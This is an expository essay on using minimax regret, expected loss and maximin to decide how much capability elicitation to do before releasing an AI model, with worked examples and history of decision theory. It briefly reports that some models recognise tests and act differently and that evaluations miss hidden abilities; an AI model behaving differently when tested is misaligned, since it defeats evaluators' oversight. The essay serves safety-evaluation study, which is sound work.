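# Minimax regret and how much capability elicitation is enough

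## What has to be decided when capability elicitation stops?

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. AI companies and government institutes do this before a release mainly to learn whether the model could help someone with harmful tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A simple question rarely brings out a model's best performance, so evaluators rewrite their prompts, connect the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser, fine-tune it (train it a little further on similar tasks), or run the same task many times and keep the best result. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in this way, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the improvement these techniques can bring to the effect of training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

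Elicitation takes time and money, and there is always another prompt to try. When the evaluators stop, someone has to decide whether to release the model or hold it back, based on what they have found. Often nobody can justify a specific probability that the model has a dangerous ability. Minimax regret is a rule for deciding without such a probability. Roughly, it favors the plan that can't fall far short of the best decision, whatever the model turns out to be capable of.

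### Why a failed test is weak evidence

If a model has written a working exploit once, it can write one. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misread a badly formatted prompt, given up early, or lacked a tool it needed. It may also have run out of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished one of AISI's simulated network attacks until the testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens.

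*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. This view had changed little by July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behavior found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. It adds that some models now recognize when they are being tested and act differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems with AI agents may appear only in real use, after pre-release testing has ended.

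Failed attempts to elicit a dangerous ability can be weak evidence that a model lacks it. Suppose a model has the ability but shows it in only one attempt out of a hundred, with each attempt independent. Fifty attempts will then all fail about 60% of the time. A model without the ability fails all fifty every time, so fifty failures are only about 1.65 times as likely if the ability is absent as if it is present. Even this assumes that the evaluators' prompts and tools can bring the ability out. If they can't, all fifty attempts would fail whether or not the model had the ability, so the failures provide no evidence either way.

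Once a model is public, many more people can probe it. Casper and colleagues cite a competition whose participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model shows in testing and the most that anyone could draw out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) connects the term with a 2024 observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models which fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with them. On this view, a claim about what a model can do describes only one testing setup unless it includes how hard the testers tried. Nobody can measure the full gap, because nobody knows its upper limit, but researchers can compare one elicitation method with another.

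*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) makes such a comparison. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. A scaffold is the software around a model that organizes its work. Starace ran five models under three scaffolds: a plain loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting, a design that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that writes a full plan before it starts. On the harder of the two task levels, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was least accurate under the plain loop, scoring 28 percentage points lower than under its best scaffold.

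That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures makes the difference 14 points. The plain loop also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. But for an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, hidden ability revealed by better tools matters as much as hidden ability revealed by a better scaffold. Two other results seem more troubling. On the easier tasks, the plain loop was Opus's strongest scaffold, so a tester could not have picked the right setup in advance by always taking the most elaborate one. Starace had also predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not show this. All of these runs had the models' extended reasoning mode switched off, so even the best score was probably lower than the models could achieve.

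### The release decision

Evaluators first choose how many attempts to make, where an attempt is one unit of elicitation effort, such as a run, a new prompt, or a round of fine-tuning. They then use the results to decide whether to release the model or withhold it. In the simplest version, there are two possible states: the model has the dangerous ability, or it lacks the ability and is safe.

Three quantities describe what is at stake:

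- c is the cost of one attempt.
- B is the benefit of releasing a safe model, compared with withholding it.
- L is the loss from releasing a dangerous one, again compared with withholding it.

The worked examples use c = 1, B = 1,000 and L = 100,000. These values are illustrative and not taken from any published estimate. With these values, a wrongful release is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and a safe release is worth a thousand attempts.

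Real ratios may be quite different from those in the example. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum of under $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. If an attempt were one such run, the example would value a safe release at $10,000, which is far too low for a system that cost billions to build. It makes more sense to treat an attempt as a larger piece of work, perhaps a few days of an engineer's time and the compute to go with it. The choice of unit doesn't affect the recommendations, which depend only on the ratios between c, B and L.

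If evaluators had a trustworthy probability of danger, π, they could easily choose without any test. Releasing gains B with probability 1 − π and loses L with probability π, so it beats withholding on average when π is below B/(L + B), which is just under 1% with the example values. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives thresholds of this kind for doctors choosing between watching a patient and treating at once. But one evaluator may put the probability at 0.5% and another at 2%. They will then make opposite decisions, and the evidence may be far too thin to show which of them is right.

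### Regret when nobody tests

Regret lets us compare the options without π. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski 2019) defines the regret of an action in a given state as the highest welfare that any available action would yield in that state, minus the welfare of the action chosen. A decision-maker using minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

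Minimax regret grew out of the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald developed from 1939 and set out in a 1950 book. Wald started from a list of the states that a decision maker considers possible. The decision maker then chooses among whole procedures, each a rule for what to do given any result the data might show. Wald judged a procedure by its average performance in each state. An elicitation plan with a release rule is one such procedure. Wald concentrated on averaging over a prior probability and on maximin, the rule that picks the best worst outcome. Leonard Savage was unhappy with maximin and proposed minimax regret in 1951. From 2004, the economist Charles Manski applied it to choosing between medical treatments using trial data, and much of the later theory follows from that work.

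In the table for the release decision, withholding has a value of zero. If the model is safe, the best choice is to release it and gain B = 1,000, so releasing has no regret and withholding has a regret of B. If the model is dangerous, the best choice is to withhold it, so withholding has no regret and releasing has a regret of L.

| Decision without a test | Regret if the model is safe | Regret if the model is dangerous | Largest regret |
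|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Withhold | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release with probability 0.0099 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

Of the two plain options, withholding wins easily, and it would win for any L greater than B. The table doesn't include the probability of danger, so a far-fetched hazard counts as much as a likely one once it is on the list of states. Some readers will reasonably find that hard to accept. If the evaluators strike the dangerous state off the list, releasing is the best choice in every remaining state and no rule is needed. Manski acknowledges that the list is subjective and expresses what the decision maker believes could occur. Under minimax regret, the evaluators don't have to say whether the danger has a probability of 0.5% or 2%, but they still have to say whether it is possible.

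The last row of the table comes from letting chance decide. Suppose the evaluators release with probability p. If the model is safe, they wrongly withhold it with probability 1 − p, and their average regret is (1 − p)B. If it is dangerous, their average regret is pL. Raising p reduces the former and increases the latter, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

(1 − p)B = pL, which gives p = B/(L + B).

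With the example values, p is 1,000/101,000, or about 0.0099, and the regret in both states is LB/(L + B), or about 990. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general result for two actions. With randomization, minimax regret is the product of the two actions' largest possible regrets divided by their sum. Without randomization, it is the smaller of those two regrets. The randomized value is always lower as long as each action is better in some state.

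*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains the advantage in terms of two kinds of error. Giving every patient treatment A rules out one kind but does nothing to limit the other. Giving some patients A and the rest B allows some of both but limits how large either can get. The argument is quite persuasive for patients, because a health service can split them into groups. It applies less well to releasing a model, which is a single event, so the split can only be a lottery. If the 1% chance of release comes up and the model is dangerous, the evaluator loses 100,000, not the average of 990.

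The lottery also helps very little here. It lowers the worst case by only about 10, the cost of ten attempts, from the 1,000 that a developer accepts by simply withholding. The reduction is always B²/(L + B), which would be half of B if the two errors were equally bad and shrinks toward zero as L grows.

### Counting the cost of the attempts

Testing has to improve on whichever figure applies, 990 or 1,000. For a fair comparison, regret has to include the cost of testing, so the elicitation problem needs a term for it that Manski's formula doesn't have. The natural benchmark is someone who already knows the state and therefore makes no attempts. Against that benchmark, evaluators who make 200 attempts and then decide correctly still have a regret of 200. Their regret is 1,200 if they withhold a safe model and 100,200 if they release a dangerous one.

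With two treatments and free data, Manski describes the regret of a procedure in a given state as the probability that it makes the wrong choice times the loss from that choice. Adding the attempts gives, for a plan that always makes n of them:

- if the model is safe, regret = cn + B × (probability of withholding it);
- if the model is dangerous, regret = cn + L × (probability of releasing it).

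The term cn appears in both lines, so more attempts add to the regret whether or not there was anything to find, though they can also reduce the chance of a mistake. A more lenient benchmark, such as the best plan available to someone who also had to test, would count less of this testing as regret, but it would also leave out part of the loss due to ignorance.

One possible plan is to make 200 attempts, release the model if all of them fail, and withhold it otherwise. Assuming a safe model never produces a false alarm, the plan's regret is 200 if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the regret is 200 plus 100,000 times the chance that the ability stays hidden through all 200 attempts. Withholding the model untested limits regret to 1,000, so the plan does better only if that chance is below 0.8%. The model from the earlier example, which shows its ability once in a hundred attempts,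 would go undetected about 13% of the time, giving a regret of roughly 13,600.

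## How do minimax regret, expected loss and maximin answer the same testing question?

Suppose now that a model with the dangerous ability shows it in each attempt with probability p = 0.02, twice as often as in the earlier example. If the attempts are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A hundred attempts miss a dangerous model about 14% of the time, 200 about 2% of the time, and 400 about once in 3,000 times.

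The evaluators choose n beforehand, make all n attempts, and release the model only if every one fails. Stopping at the first success would save attempts on a dangerous model, but a fixed number makes the criteria easier to compare. The example assumes that the evaluators know p, which real evaluators rarely do. The other values are illustrative and unchanged (c = 1, B = 1,000 and L = 100,000).

Questions of this kind are old. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision-maker who can either stop and act or pay for another observation, and they solved the case of two actions with a constant cost per observation. In the elicitation example, the three criteria all start from the same outcomes:

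| Plan | Outcome if safe | Outcome if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Withhold untested | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release untested | 1,000 | −100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Make n attempts, release if all fail | 1,000 − n | −n − 100,000e^(−0.02n) | n | n + 100,000e^(−0.02n) |

### Minimax regret: about 380 attempts

For any plan that tests, regret is higher if the model is dangerous, because the evaluators pay for the same n attempts and may also miss the ability. Leaving lotteries aside for now, the evaluators should therefore choose n to minimize cn + Le^(−pn).

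One more attempt costs c. It also lowers the expected loss from a miss by about pLe^(−pn), a saving that shrinks as the attempts add up. The best place to stop is where the two are equal:

pLe^(−pn) = c, which gives n = ln(pL/c)/p.

With the example values, n is ln(2,000)/0.02, or about 380. The chance of missing a dangerous model is then 1 in 2,000, which adds 50 to the expected regret, so the worst regret is about 430. Withholding the model untested has a worst regret of 1,000, so testing is better. If B were less than 430, withholding the model untested would be better.

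Stopping too early causes much more regret than going on too long. The worst-case regret is about 2,030 with 200 attempts and about 505 with 500, so an evaluator who is unsure of the optimum should err toward more attempts. The recommended effort grows slowly as the possible loss L increases, because L appears only inside the logarithm.

### Expected loss: anything from none to about 354

If the evaluators have a prior probability π that the model is dangerous, a plan with n attempts has an expected regret of cn + πLe^(−pn). By the same reasoning, this is lowest at n = ln(πpL/c)/p. The evaluators must also compare this plan with releasing or withholding the model without testing it. Averaging outcomes instead of regrets leads to the same choice, since the two averages differ by (1 − π)B for every plan.

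| Prior π | Best plan | Its expected regret | Expected regret of the 380-attempt plan | Regret of the best plan if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | Release untested | 10 | 380 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 150 attempts | 200 | 381 | 5,150 |
| 0.1 | 265 attempts | 315 | 385 | 765 |
| 0.5 | 345 attempts | 395 | 405 | 445 |
| 0.9 | Withhold untested | 100 | 425 | 0 |

When π is below 0.0005, even the first attempt would increase expected loss, so the evaluators release the model untested. Above that point, the number of attempts rises with π, reaching about 354 when π is about 0.60. At higher values of π it drops to zero, because the evaluators think a safe result is too unlikely to justify looking for one, and they withhold the model without testing it.

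Testing also makes disagreements about π less important. The evaluators who put the danger at 0.5% and 2% disagreed about releasing without testing. With testing, they would make about 115 and 184 attempts, respectively, and then follow the same release rule.

Bayesian decision theory values a test by how much its results reduce the expected loss from the final decision, a quantity called the value of sample information. At a prior of 1%, the best decision without testing has an expected loss of 990, and 150 attempts reduce this to 50. The information is therefore worth 940, while the attempts themselves add 150 to the loss. At a prior of 0.0001, the best decision without testing has an expected loss of 10, so no test, however accurate, could be worth more than ten attempts. An evaluator with good grounds for that prior would waste nearly all of the 380 attempts.

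This is the main argument for expected loss, and it is strong when there is a defensible prior. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough*, study the choice between adopting a policy, rejecting it and paying for a follow-up study. They call averaging over a prior natural when researchers can elicit a credible distribution of policy effects or estimate one from comparable studies. They also warn that the next case may not come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. That warning applies particularly to AI developers. A developer may have tested twenty earlier models and found the ability in none, but the next model is usually meant to be more capable than all of them.

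The last column of the table shows how much harm a bad prior can do. An evaluator who sets π at 1% makes 150 attempts and misses one dangerous model in twenty. This plan has a lower expected regret than the 380-attempt plan if the right value of π is below about 4.7%, and a higher one above that. So the evaluator can prefer 150 attempts without knowing π exactly, but needs good reason to rule out 5%.

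### Maximin: no attempts at all

Maximin compares plans by their worst outcomes, without subtracting those from the best available. Withholding the model untested gives zero whether or not it is dangerous. Any plan that might end in release has a negative outcome if the model is dangerous, because each test attempt lowers the outcome and testing may still miss the danger. Under maximin, the evaluators therefore withhold the model without testing it. Choosing between plans by lottery doesn't help, since any chance of release makes the worst average outcome negative.

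Under maximin, the evaluators would withhold the model even if attempts were free and they made 1,000 of them, all of which failed. With that many attempts, the chance of missing a dangerous model would be about two in a billion, and the expected loss from a miss would be about 0.0002. Releasing the model after 1,000 failures would gain 1,000 if it were safe.

In a 1951 review of Wald's book on statistical decisions, Savage objected that Wald had not distinguished regret from the negative of a person's income (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). Minimizing the largest negative of income is the same as maximizing the smallest income, which is maximin. Savage called this rule ultra-pessimistic and pointed out that in some problems no amount of experimentation would change the choice it recommends.

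*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) illustrates maximin with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. A person who follows maximin, guarding against the largest negative income, throws the ladder away whatever tests of it tend to show. Savage judged this rule "utterly untenable for statistics" but did not extend that judgment to minimax regret.

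According to Savage, Wald regarded as typical those problems in which the best available income is zero in every state, and in such problems maximin and minimax regret coincide. The elicitation example becomes one of these problems if we subtract 1,000 from both payoffs for a safe model, so that releasing it counts as 0 instead of 1,000 and withholding it counts as −1,000 instead of 0. The differences between the options stay the same, yet evaluators using maximin without lotteries would now make 380 attempts. Expected loss and minimax regret give the same answers with either set of payoffs. Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than forgoing a benefit of the same size may reply that withholding should still count as zero. That is probably the best defense of maximin here, but it still leaves evaluators ignoring a nearly perfect free test.

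The problem extends beyond odd examples. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a policy maker who chooses between a new policy and the status quo using normally distributed data. They prove that keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal under maximin if the status quo's worst outcome occurs in at least one state where it is the right choice. In that state, no rule can improve on the status quo, however much data the rule uses, so no rule can have a better worst case. The elicitation example satisfies the condition because withholding a model always has a value of zero.

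In a footnote to *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, Adusumilli (2022) sets the criterion aside for the same reason, which is that a decision-maker using it would never experiment. Epanomeritakis and Viviano find that it leads to never approving a policy.

Minimax regret can also be ultra-pessimistic in Savage's sense. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example in which it is and maximin is not. He also proves that for every payoff table with at least three states, whether or not it is in regret form, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultra-pessimistic. Something similar happens in the elicitation example if the evaluators add a third state, in which the model has the ability but no attempt can bring it out. Failed attempts can't distinguish that state from safety, and without lotteries the evaluators again withhold the model untested. Montiel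 Olea and colleagues mention this dispute and consider the problem more serious for maximin, because researchers have found minimax-regret rules that use the data in many realistic problems.

### Letting chance decide whether to test

Evaluators using minimax regret can do slightly better than 430 with a lottery. Withholding untested has no regret if the model is dangerous, which is where the testing plan does worst. A small chance of withholding therefore lowers the largest regret. Let q be the probability of testing, and let the test have 354 attempts, which leaves an expected loss of about 84 from missing a dangerous model. The expected regrets are:

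- if the model is safe, 354q + 1,000(1 − q);
- if the model is dangerous, (354 + 84)q.

They are equal when q is about 0.92, and both are then about 404.

The expected-loss calculation shows that no plan has a lower worst regret than the lottery. At a prior of about 0.596, making 354 attempts and withholding without testing both have an expected regret of about 404, and no other plan has less. A plan's average regret over the two states can't exceed its worst regret, so every plan has a worst regret of at least 404, and the lottery's is exactly that. The best plan's expected regret is below 404 at any other prior, which makes 0.596 the least favorable prior.

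The two figures agree because of the minimax theorem. One is the smallest worst-case regret that any plan can achieve. The other is found by working out the lowest achievable expected regret under each prior and taking the largest of these values. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the corresponding quantities are equal in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Wald applied the idea to statistics by treating Nature as the opponent. The equality is guaranteed only when lotteries are allowed. Without them, the smallest worst-case regret in the example is 430, while the other figure is still 404.

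The lottery has little practical value. It lowers the worst regret by the cost of about 26 attempts, but it carries a 1-in-13 chance that the developer shelves an untested model. Few developers would agree to that, and a regulator would find it hard to explain. The lottery is mainly useful for showing how minimax regret relates to expected loss.

### Does minimax regret hide a prior?

Someone could object that the evaluators have a prior after all. The lottery is also a best plan for someone who thinks the model has a 60% chance of being dangerous, which most people would consider far too high for most models. If evaluators act as if they believed it, the objection goes, they should have to defend it.

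The figure of 60% follows from the costs and changes with them. If the benefit of releasing a safe model doubles to 2,000, the least favorable prior rises to about 79%, and if the benefit is halved to 500, the prior falls to about 27%. Nothing about the model has changed, so the figure can't be an estimate of how dangerous the model is. Epanomeritakis and Viviano similarly find that the least favorable prior in their problem changes with the cost of further data. Wald described his priors as mathematical tools and denied that he was assuming a real one. Giocoli quotes him as writing, about the game against Nature, that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the statistician's risk.

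Someone who held the 60% belief would also have no reason to prefer the lottery. They would be indifferent between testing and withholding, so a 92% chance of one would be no better to them than simply choosing either.

The plan of 380 attempts without a lottery doesn't match any prior. The expected-loss formula gives 380 only when π is 1, and an evaluator who is certain that the model is dangerous has no reason to test it. This is a slight weakness, because Wald proved that for any rule that is not best under any prior, some other rule is best under a prior and does at least as well. Here, evaluators could make 354 attempts with probability 0.96 and otherwise withhold the model without testing it. Their regret would still be 380 if the model were safe, but it would be about 421 instead of 430 if the model were dangerous. The difference is so small that avoiding a lottery seems well worth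 it.

The objection still holds in part, because evaluators who use minimax regret make about as many attempts as someone who thinks the danger more likely than not, even when they have evidence that it is rare. Savage's example from the 1950s is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A person using minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though almost anyone at the time would have bet against obsolescence.

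Savage also gave the example of estimating an unknown proportion from a very large sample. With 100,000 observations, the minimax estimate improves on the ordinary one by 0.64% if the true proportion is exactly one half. The ordinary estimate is better once the proportion is more than about 0.04 away from one half, so the minimax estimate isn't worth using unless there is a particular reason to expect a value near one half. Savage concluded that minimax regret is "at best a rule of thumb."

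He was nevertheless willing to use it when the largest possible regret is small compared with what other serious options put at risk. He thought such cases were common because observations often take little effort compared with what depends on them. The elicitation example fits fairly well. Testing reduces the worst regret from 1,000 to 430, while the plan based on a 1% prior risks 5,150. Manski similarly recommends using maximum regret to judge how informative a clinical trial is. The example fits less well if the evaluators have solid evidence that the danger is around 1 in 10,000, because 380 attempts would then be a lot of testing to protect against a very unlikely state.

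### Using a prior without relying on it completely

Evaluators often know something about the danger but can't agree on a probability. Savage's defense of minimax regret was largely about groups like this, whose members want the same things but hold different priors. Each member works out how much worse a proposed plan is, under their own prior, than the plan they would have chosen alone. The group then picks the plan for which the largest of these shortfalls is smallest. Savage wrote in his 1951 review, as quoted by Giocoli, that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible."

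The evaluators with priors of 0.5% and 2% could use this rule. On their own, they would make 115 and 184 attempts, respectively. Together they would make about 154, and each would consider that plan only about 12 units worse than their preferred one. The group would make far fewer attempts than the 380 under ordinary minimax regret because it considers only the priors its members hold.

Savage saw problems with this version too. It is undemocratic, since an opinion held by one person has as much influence as the same opinion held by ten. Members could also misstate their priors to pull the result their way. In a release decision, staff who want to ship the model and staff who want to stop it would both have a motive to misstate theirs.

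Epanomeritakis and Viviano offer a compromise for a decision-maker who has one prior and only partly trusts it. In their problem, researchers pay for a follow-up study when the first estimate, divided by its standard error, is too close to zero. Minimax regret and expected loss give different cutoffs for "too close." The decision-maker chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, averages the significance levels of the two cutoffs with weight λ on expected loss, and uses the cutoff at that level. Switching fully from minimax regret to expected loss would lower average regret under the prior but raise worst-case regret. The compromise achieves at least a fraction λ of that reduction and incurs at most a fraction λ of that increase. Their proof covers normally distributed estimates and priors that are symmetric around zero, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that either has an ability or lacks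 it.

A similar compromise works in the elicitation example, though this is an illustration and not their result. The evaluators average the two plans' probabilities of missing a dangerous model instead of significance levels. The minimax-regret plan misses 1 in 2,000, and the plan based on a 1% prior misses 1 in 20. The same guarantee holds because each further cut in the miss probability takes more attempts than the last.

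With λ = 0.1, the evaluators accept a miss probability of about 0.55%, which takes about 261 attempts. Their expected regret falls from 381 to 266 if the 1% prior is right, while their worst regret rises from 430 to about 806. These changes are 63% of the reduction in expected regret and 8% of the increase in worst regret that would come from trusting the prior fully. With λ = 0.5, they make 184 attempts, and expected regret falls to 209, but worst regret rises to about 2,700. In this example, a little trust in the prior achieves most of the possible reduction in expected regret, and more trust mainly increases the worst regret.

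## When is the effort that minimizes regret finite, and does a catastrophic loss change that?

The testing plans so far have all ended within about 400 attempts, assuming a loss of 100,000 and an ability that appears once in fifty attempts. A larger loss calls for more testing, but no loss, however large, justifies testing forever as long as attempts cost something and the evaluators can withhold the model.

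### A limit that holds however large the loss is

The argument has three steps.

1. In any state, regret is the cost of the attempts plus any loss from a wrong decision. Neither part can be negative, so regret is at least c times the expected number of attempts in that state.
2. Without any test, the best lottery between releasing and withholding has a worst regret of LB/(L + B). The best plan's worst regret can't be higher than that.
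3. The expected cost of the attempts therefore can't be higher either, so in every state

expected attempts ≤ LB/((L + B)c) < B/c.

With the example values, the limit is about 990 attempts. It stays below B/c (1,000 attempts) even if L is a trillion. Without lotteries, the limit is B/c.

L drops out because the evaluators can avoid the whole loss by withholding the model. They lose at most B by doing so, so no test can be worth more than B. The same reasoning works for expected loss: with a prior π, they lose (1 − π)B on average by withholding, so average effort can't exceed (1 − π)B/c.

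The argument doesn't use the detection formula or assume that attempts are independent, so it also applies to a plan that changes its prompts halfway through or stops at the first success. However, it limits the average number of attempts, not the maximum, so a plan that responds to its results could occasionally run much longer. If the average is at most 1,000, the chance of making 10,000 or more attempts is at most 10%.

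When attempts are cheap, the limit is too loose to be useful. If each attempt is a single $10 run and a safe release is worth $1 billion, the limit is 100 million runs. To find out how many attempts are worth making, we need to know how quickly they reduce the chance of a miss.

### How effort changes as the loss grows

In the example, the best number of attempts is ln(pL/c)/p, where p = 0.02 is the chance that a dangerous model shows its ability in one attempt, L is the loss from a miss, and c is the cost of an attempt. At that number, the expected loss from a miss is c/p, or 50, whatever the value of L, so the worst regret is the cost of the attempts plus 50.

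| Loss L | Attempts | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Worst regret |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 380 | 1 in 2,000 | 430 |
| 1,000,000 | 495 | 1 in 20,000 | 545 |
| 1 billion | 841 | 1 in 20 million | 891 |
| 8.9 billion | 950 | 1 in 178 million | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 0 (withhold) | none | 1,000 |

Every tenfold increase in L adds about 115 attempts to the recommended effort. When L reaches about 8.9 billion, testing has the same worst-case regret as withholding the model untested. Above that, withholding is better, and the recommended effort drops from 950 attempts to zero, because an adequate test would take more effort than the value of a safe model justifies.

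The crossover is at L = (c/p)e^(pB/c − 1), which grows exponentially with B. If a safe release is worth 500 instead of 1,000, the evaluators give up testing once L exceeds about 405,000. If it is worth 2,000, L would have to exceed 4 billion billion. A developer with a valuable model and cheap attempts is therefore unlikely to reach the crossover just because the possible loss is large. The crossover could be much lower if the ability is hard to find.

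The sudden drop in effort also depends on ruling out lotteries. If evaluators can randomize, their average effort declines gradually as the loss grows. At a loss of 1 trillion, they would make about 940 attempts with probability 0.13 and otherwise withhold the model untested, for an average of about 125 attempts. Minimizing expected loss also produces a sudden drop, but at a higher loss. An evaluator with a 1% prior would test the model for losses up to about 730 billion and withhold it for larger ones.

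If the list of states includes a danger with no upper limit on the loss, any plan that might release the dangerous model has unlimited regret. The evaluators then withhold every model untested, as they would under maximin. This is probably the most serious problem with using minimax regret for catastrophes, because a single such state, however unlikely, blocks every release.

Studies of treatment choice often avoid this difficulty because larger effects are easier to detect. In Epanomeritakis and Viviano's problem, a very harmful policy would look bad in almost any sample, so the worst case is an effect of moderate size, and the optimal cutoff doesn't depend on how large effects could be. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports a similar pattern in Manski and Tetenov's comparison of two ways to choose between treatments. With a conventional significance test and 145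 patients per treatment, regret was highest when the treatments' success rates differed by about 0.08. Dangerous abilities in AI models needn't follow this pattern. An ability that could kill a million people may be no easier to elicit than one that could kill ten, so the table holds p fixed while L grows.

### What the limit needs

The effort that minimizes regret is finite only if each attempt has a positive cost. If attempts are free, another one can only help, so no finite number is best. Epanomeritakis and Viviano similarly find that as the cost of a follow-up study approaches zero, the evidence needed for an immediate decision grows without bound. They also calculate a break-even cost, the A-value. Under minimax regret, a researcher should pay for the follow-up only if it costs less than this.

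They applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programs, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up as precise as the original study. The median break-even cost was about $3,500. At a cost of $500,000, only three of the programs justified a follow-up. In the elicitation example, the break-even cost is about 2.6 per attempt. At that cost the evaluators would make about 330 attempts, but at any higher cost they would make none and withhold the model.

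Lowering the cost of each attempt raises the limit much more than it raises the recommended number of attempts. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.01, the limit rises from 1,000 to 100,000 attempts, but the recommended number rises only from 380 to 610. The worst regret falls from 430 to less than 7.

Even if every attempt has a positive cost, the effort that minimizes regret can be infinite if that cost keeps falling toward zero. If each attempt cost 3% less than the one before, an endless series would cost about 33 times as much as the first attempt, and in the example every further attempt would save more than it cost. Real attempts use staff time and computing power, so their cost probably can't fall below some minimum.

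The evaluators also need a fallback, meaning something they can do without testing whose regret has a known ceiling. In the example, they can withhold the model. The limit of B/c can fail in several situations:

- **Withholding may be as dangerous as releasing.** Suppose a government needs a model to defend its networks, and going without it could also cost L. The general limit becomes L/(2c), which grows in proportion to the loss. The detection formula still gives a finite answer for any particular L, but withholding no longer puts a ceiling on it. At a loss of 1 trillion, the evaluators would make about 1,186 attempts.
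- **The cost of withholding may have no ceiling.** If a safe model might bring unlimited benefits, withholding it has unlimited regret. Releasing it untested still has a regret of at most L, so expected effort can't exceed L/c. If L has no ceiling either, every plan in the example has unlimited worst regret, and minimax regret can't rank them.
- **The model may already be public.** Withholding is then impossible, and only harm that someone can still prevent counts toward regret. Suppose defenses costing 300 would prevent the harm. Putting them in place untested has a worst regret of 300, so the limit falls to 300 attempts. If the preventable loss is 100,000, the best test still has a worst regret of 430, so the defenders should skip it and pay for the defenses. If nobody can do anything about the danger, testing can't improve the decision, and the recommended effort is zero.

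### Giving one kind of error more weight

Some decision-makers want to treat harm from acting as worse than an equal loss from failing to act, even after accounting for the difference between L and B. Tetenov (2012) adapted minimax regret for them in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*. His decision-maker chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one after seeing a limited sample of results from the new one.

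Type I regret is the expected loss from adopting a new treatment that is worse, and Type II regret is the expected loss from rejecting one that is better. Tetenov multiplies the largest Type I regret by a weight K and looks for the rule that minimizes the larger of the two:

max{K × largest Type I regret, largest Type II regret}.

When the estimated benefit follows a normal distribution, the best rule is to adopt the new treatment if the estimate exceeds a cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces Type I regret and increases Type II regret, so the best cutoff makes the two weighted regrets equal. With equal weights (K = 1), the cutoff is zero, and the decision-maker adopts whichever treatment looks better. The cutoff rises with K but is proportional to the standard error, so it shrinks as the sample grows (Opocher, 2026, *Producing Policy Recommendations*).

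| Weight K | Cutoff in standard errors | Equivalent one-sided test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 34% |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% |

A conventional 5% test therefore treats adopting a worse treatment as about a hundred times as bad as missing an equally large improvement. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that a weight of 19 would be enough if every error of the same kind counted equally. Regret also depends on the size of the error, so adopting a slightly worse treatment hardly matters, and justifying the same caution takes a much larger weight. When the two errors are equally bad, this caution can raise the worst regret. In Manski and Tetenov's comparison, the worst regret was 0.05 for the 5% test and 0.01 for choosing the treatment with better results.

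In the elicitation example, a single success proves that the model is dangerous, so there is no cutoff to raise, and the extra weight leads to more attempts instead. If the evaluators multiply the loss from a wrongful release by K, KL replaces L in the detection formula, and K = 10 raises the number of attempts from 380 to 495. The limit of 1,000 still holds, because withholding the model untested has the same regret as before. Evaluators who chose a high L because they especially dislike causing harm would count that concern twice if they also applied K.

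Tetenov doubts that loss aversion can explain conventional test levels, because the weights would have to be extreme. He suggests that strict tests also deter people from submitting innovations they know to be bad. A proponent who must pay for a trial won't submit a bad innovation if the chance of wrongful approval, multiplied by the gain from approval, is less than the cost of the trial. In the elicitation example, a developer who knew the model was dangerous would have a 1-in-2,000 chance of passing the 380-attempt test, so paying for the test would be worthwhile only if the developer stood to gain more than 760,000 from release.

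### What if only the worst outcomes matter?

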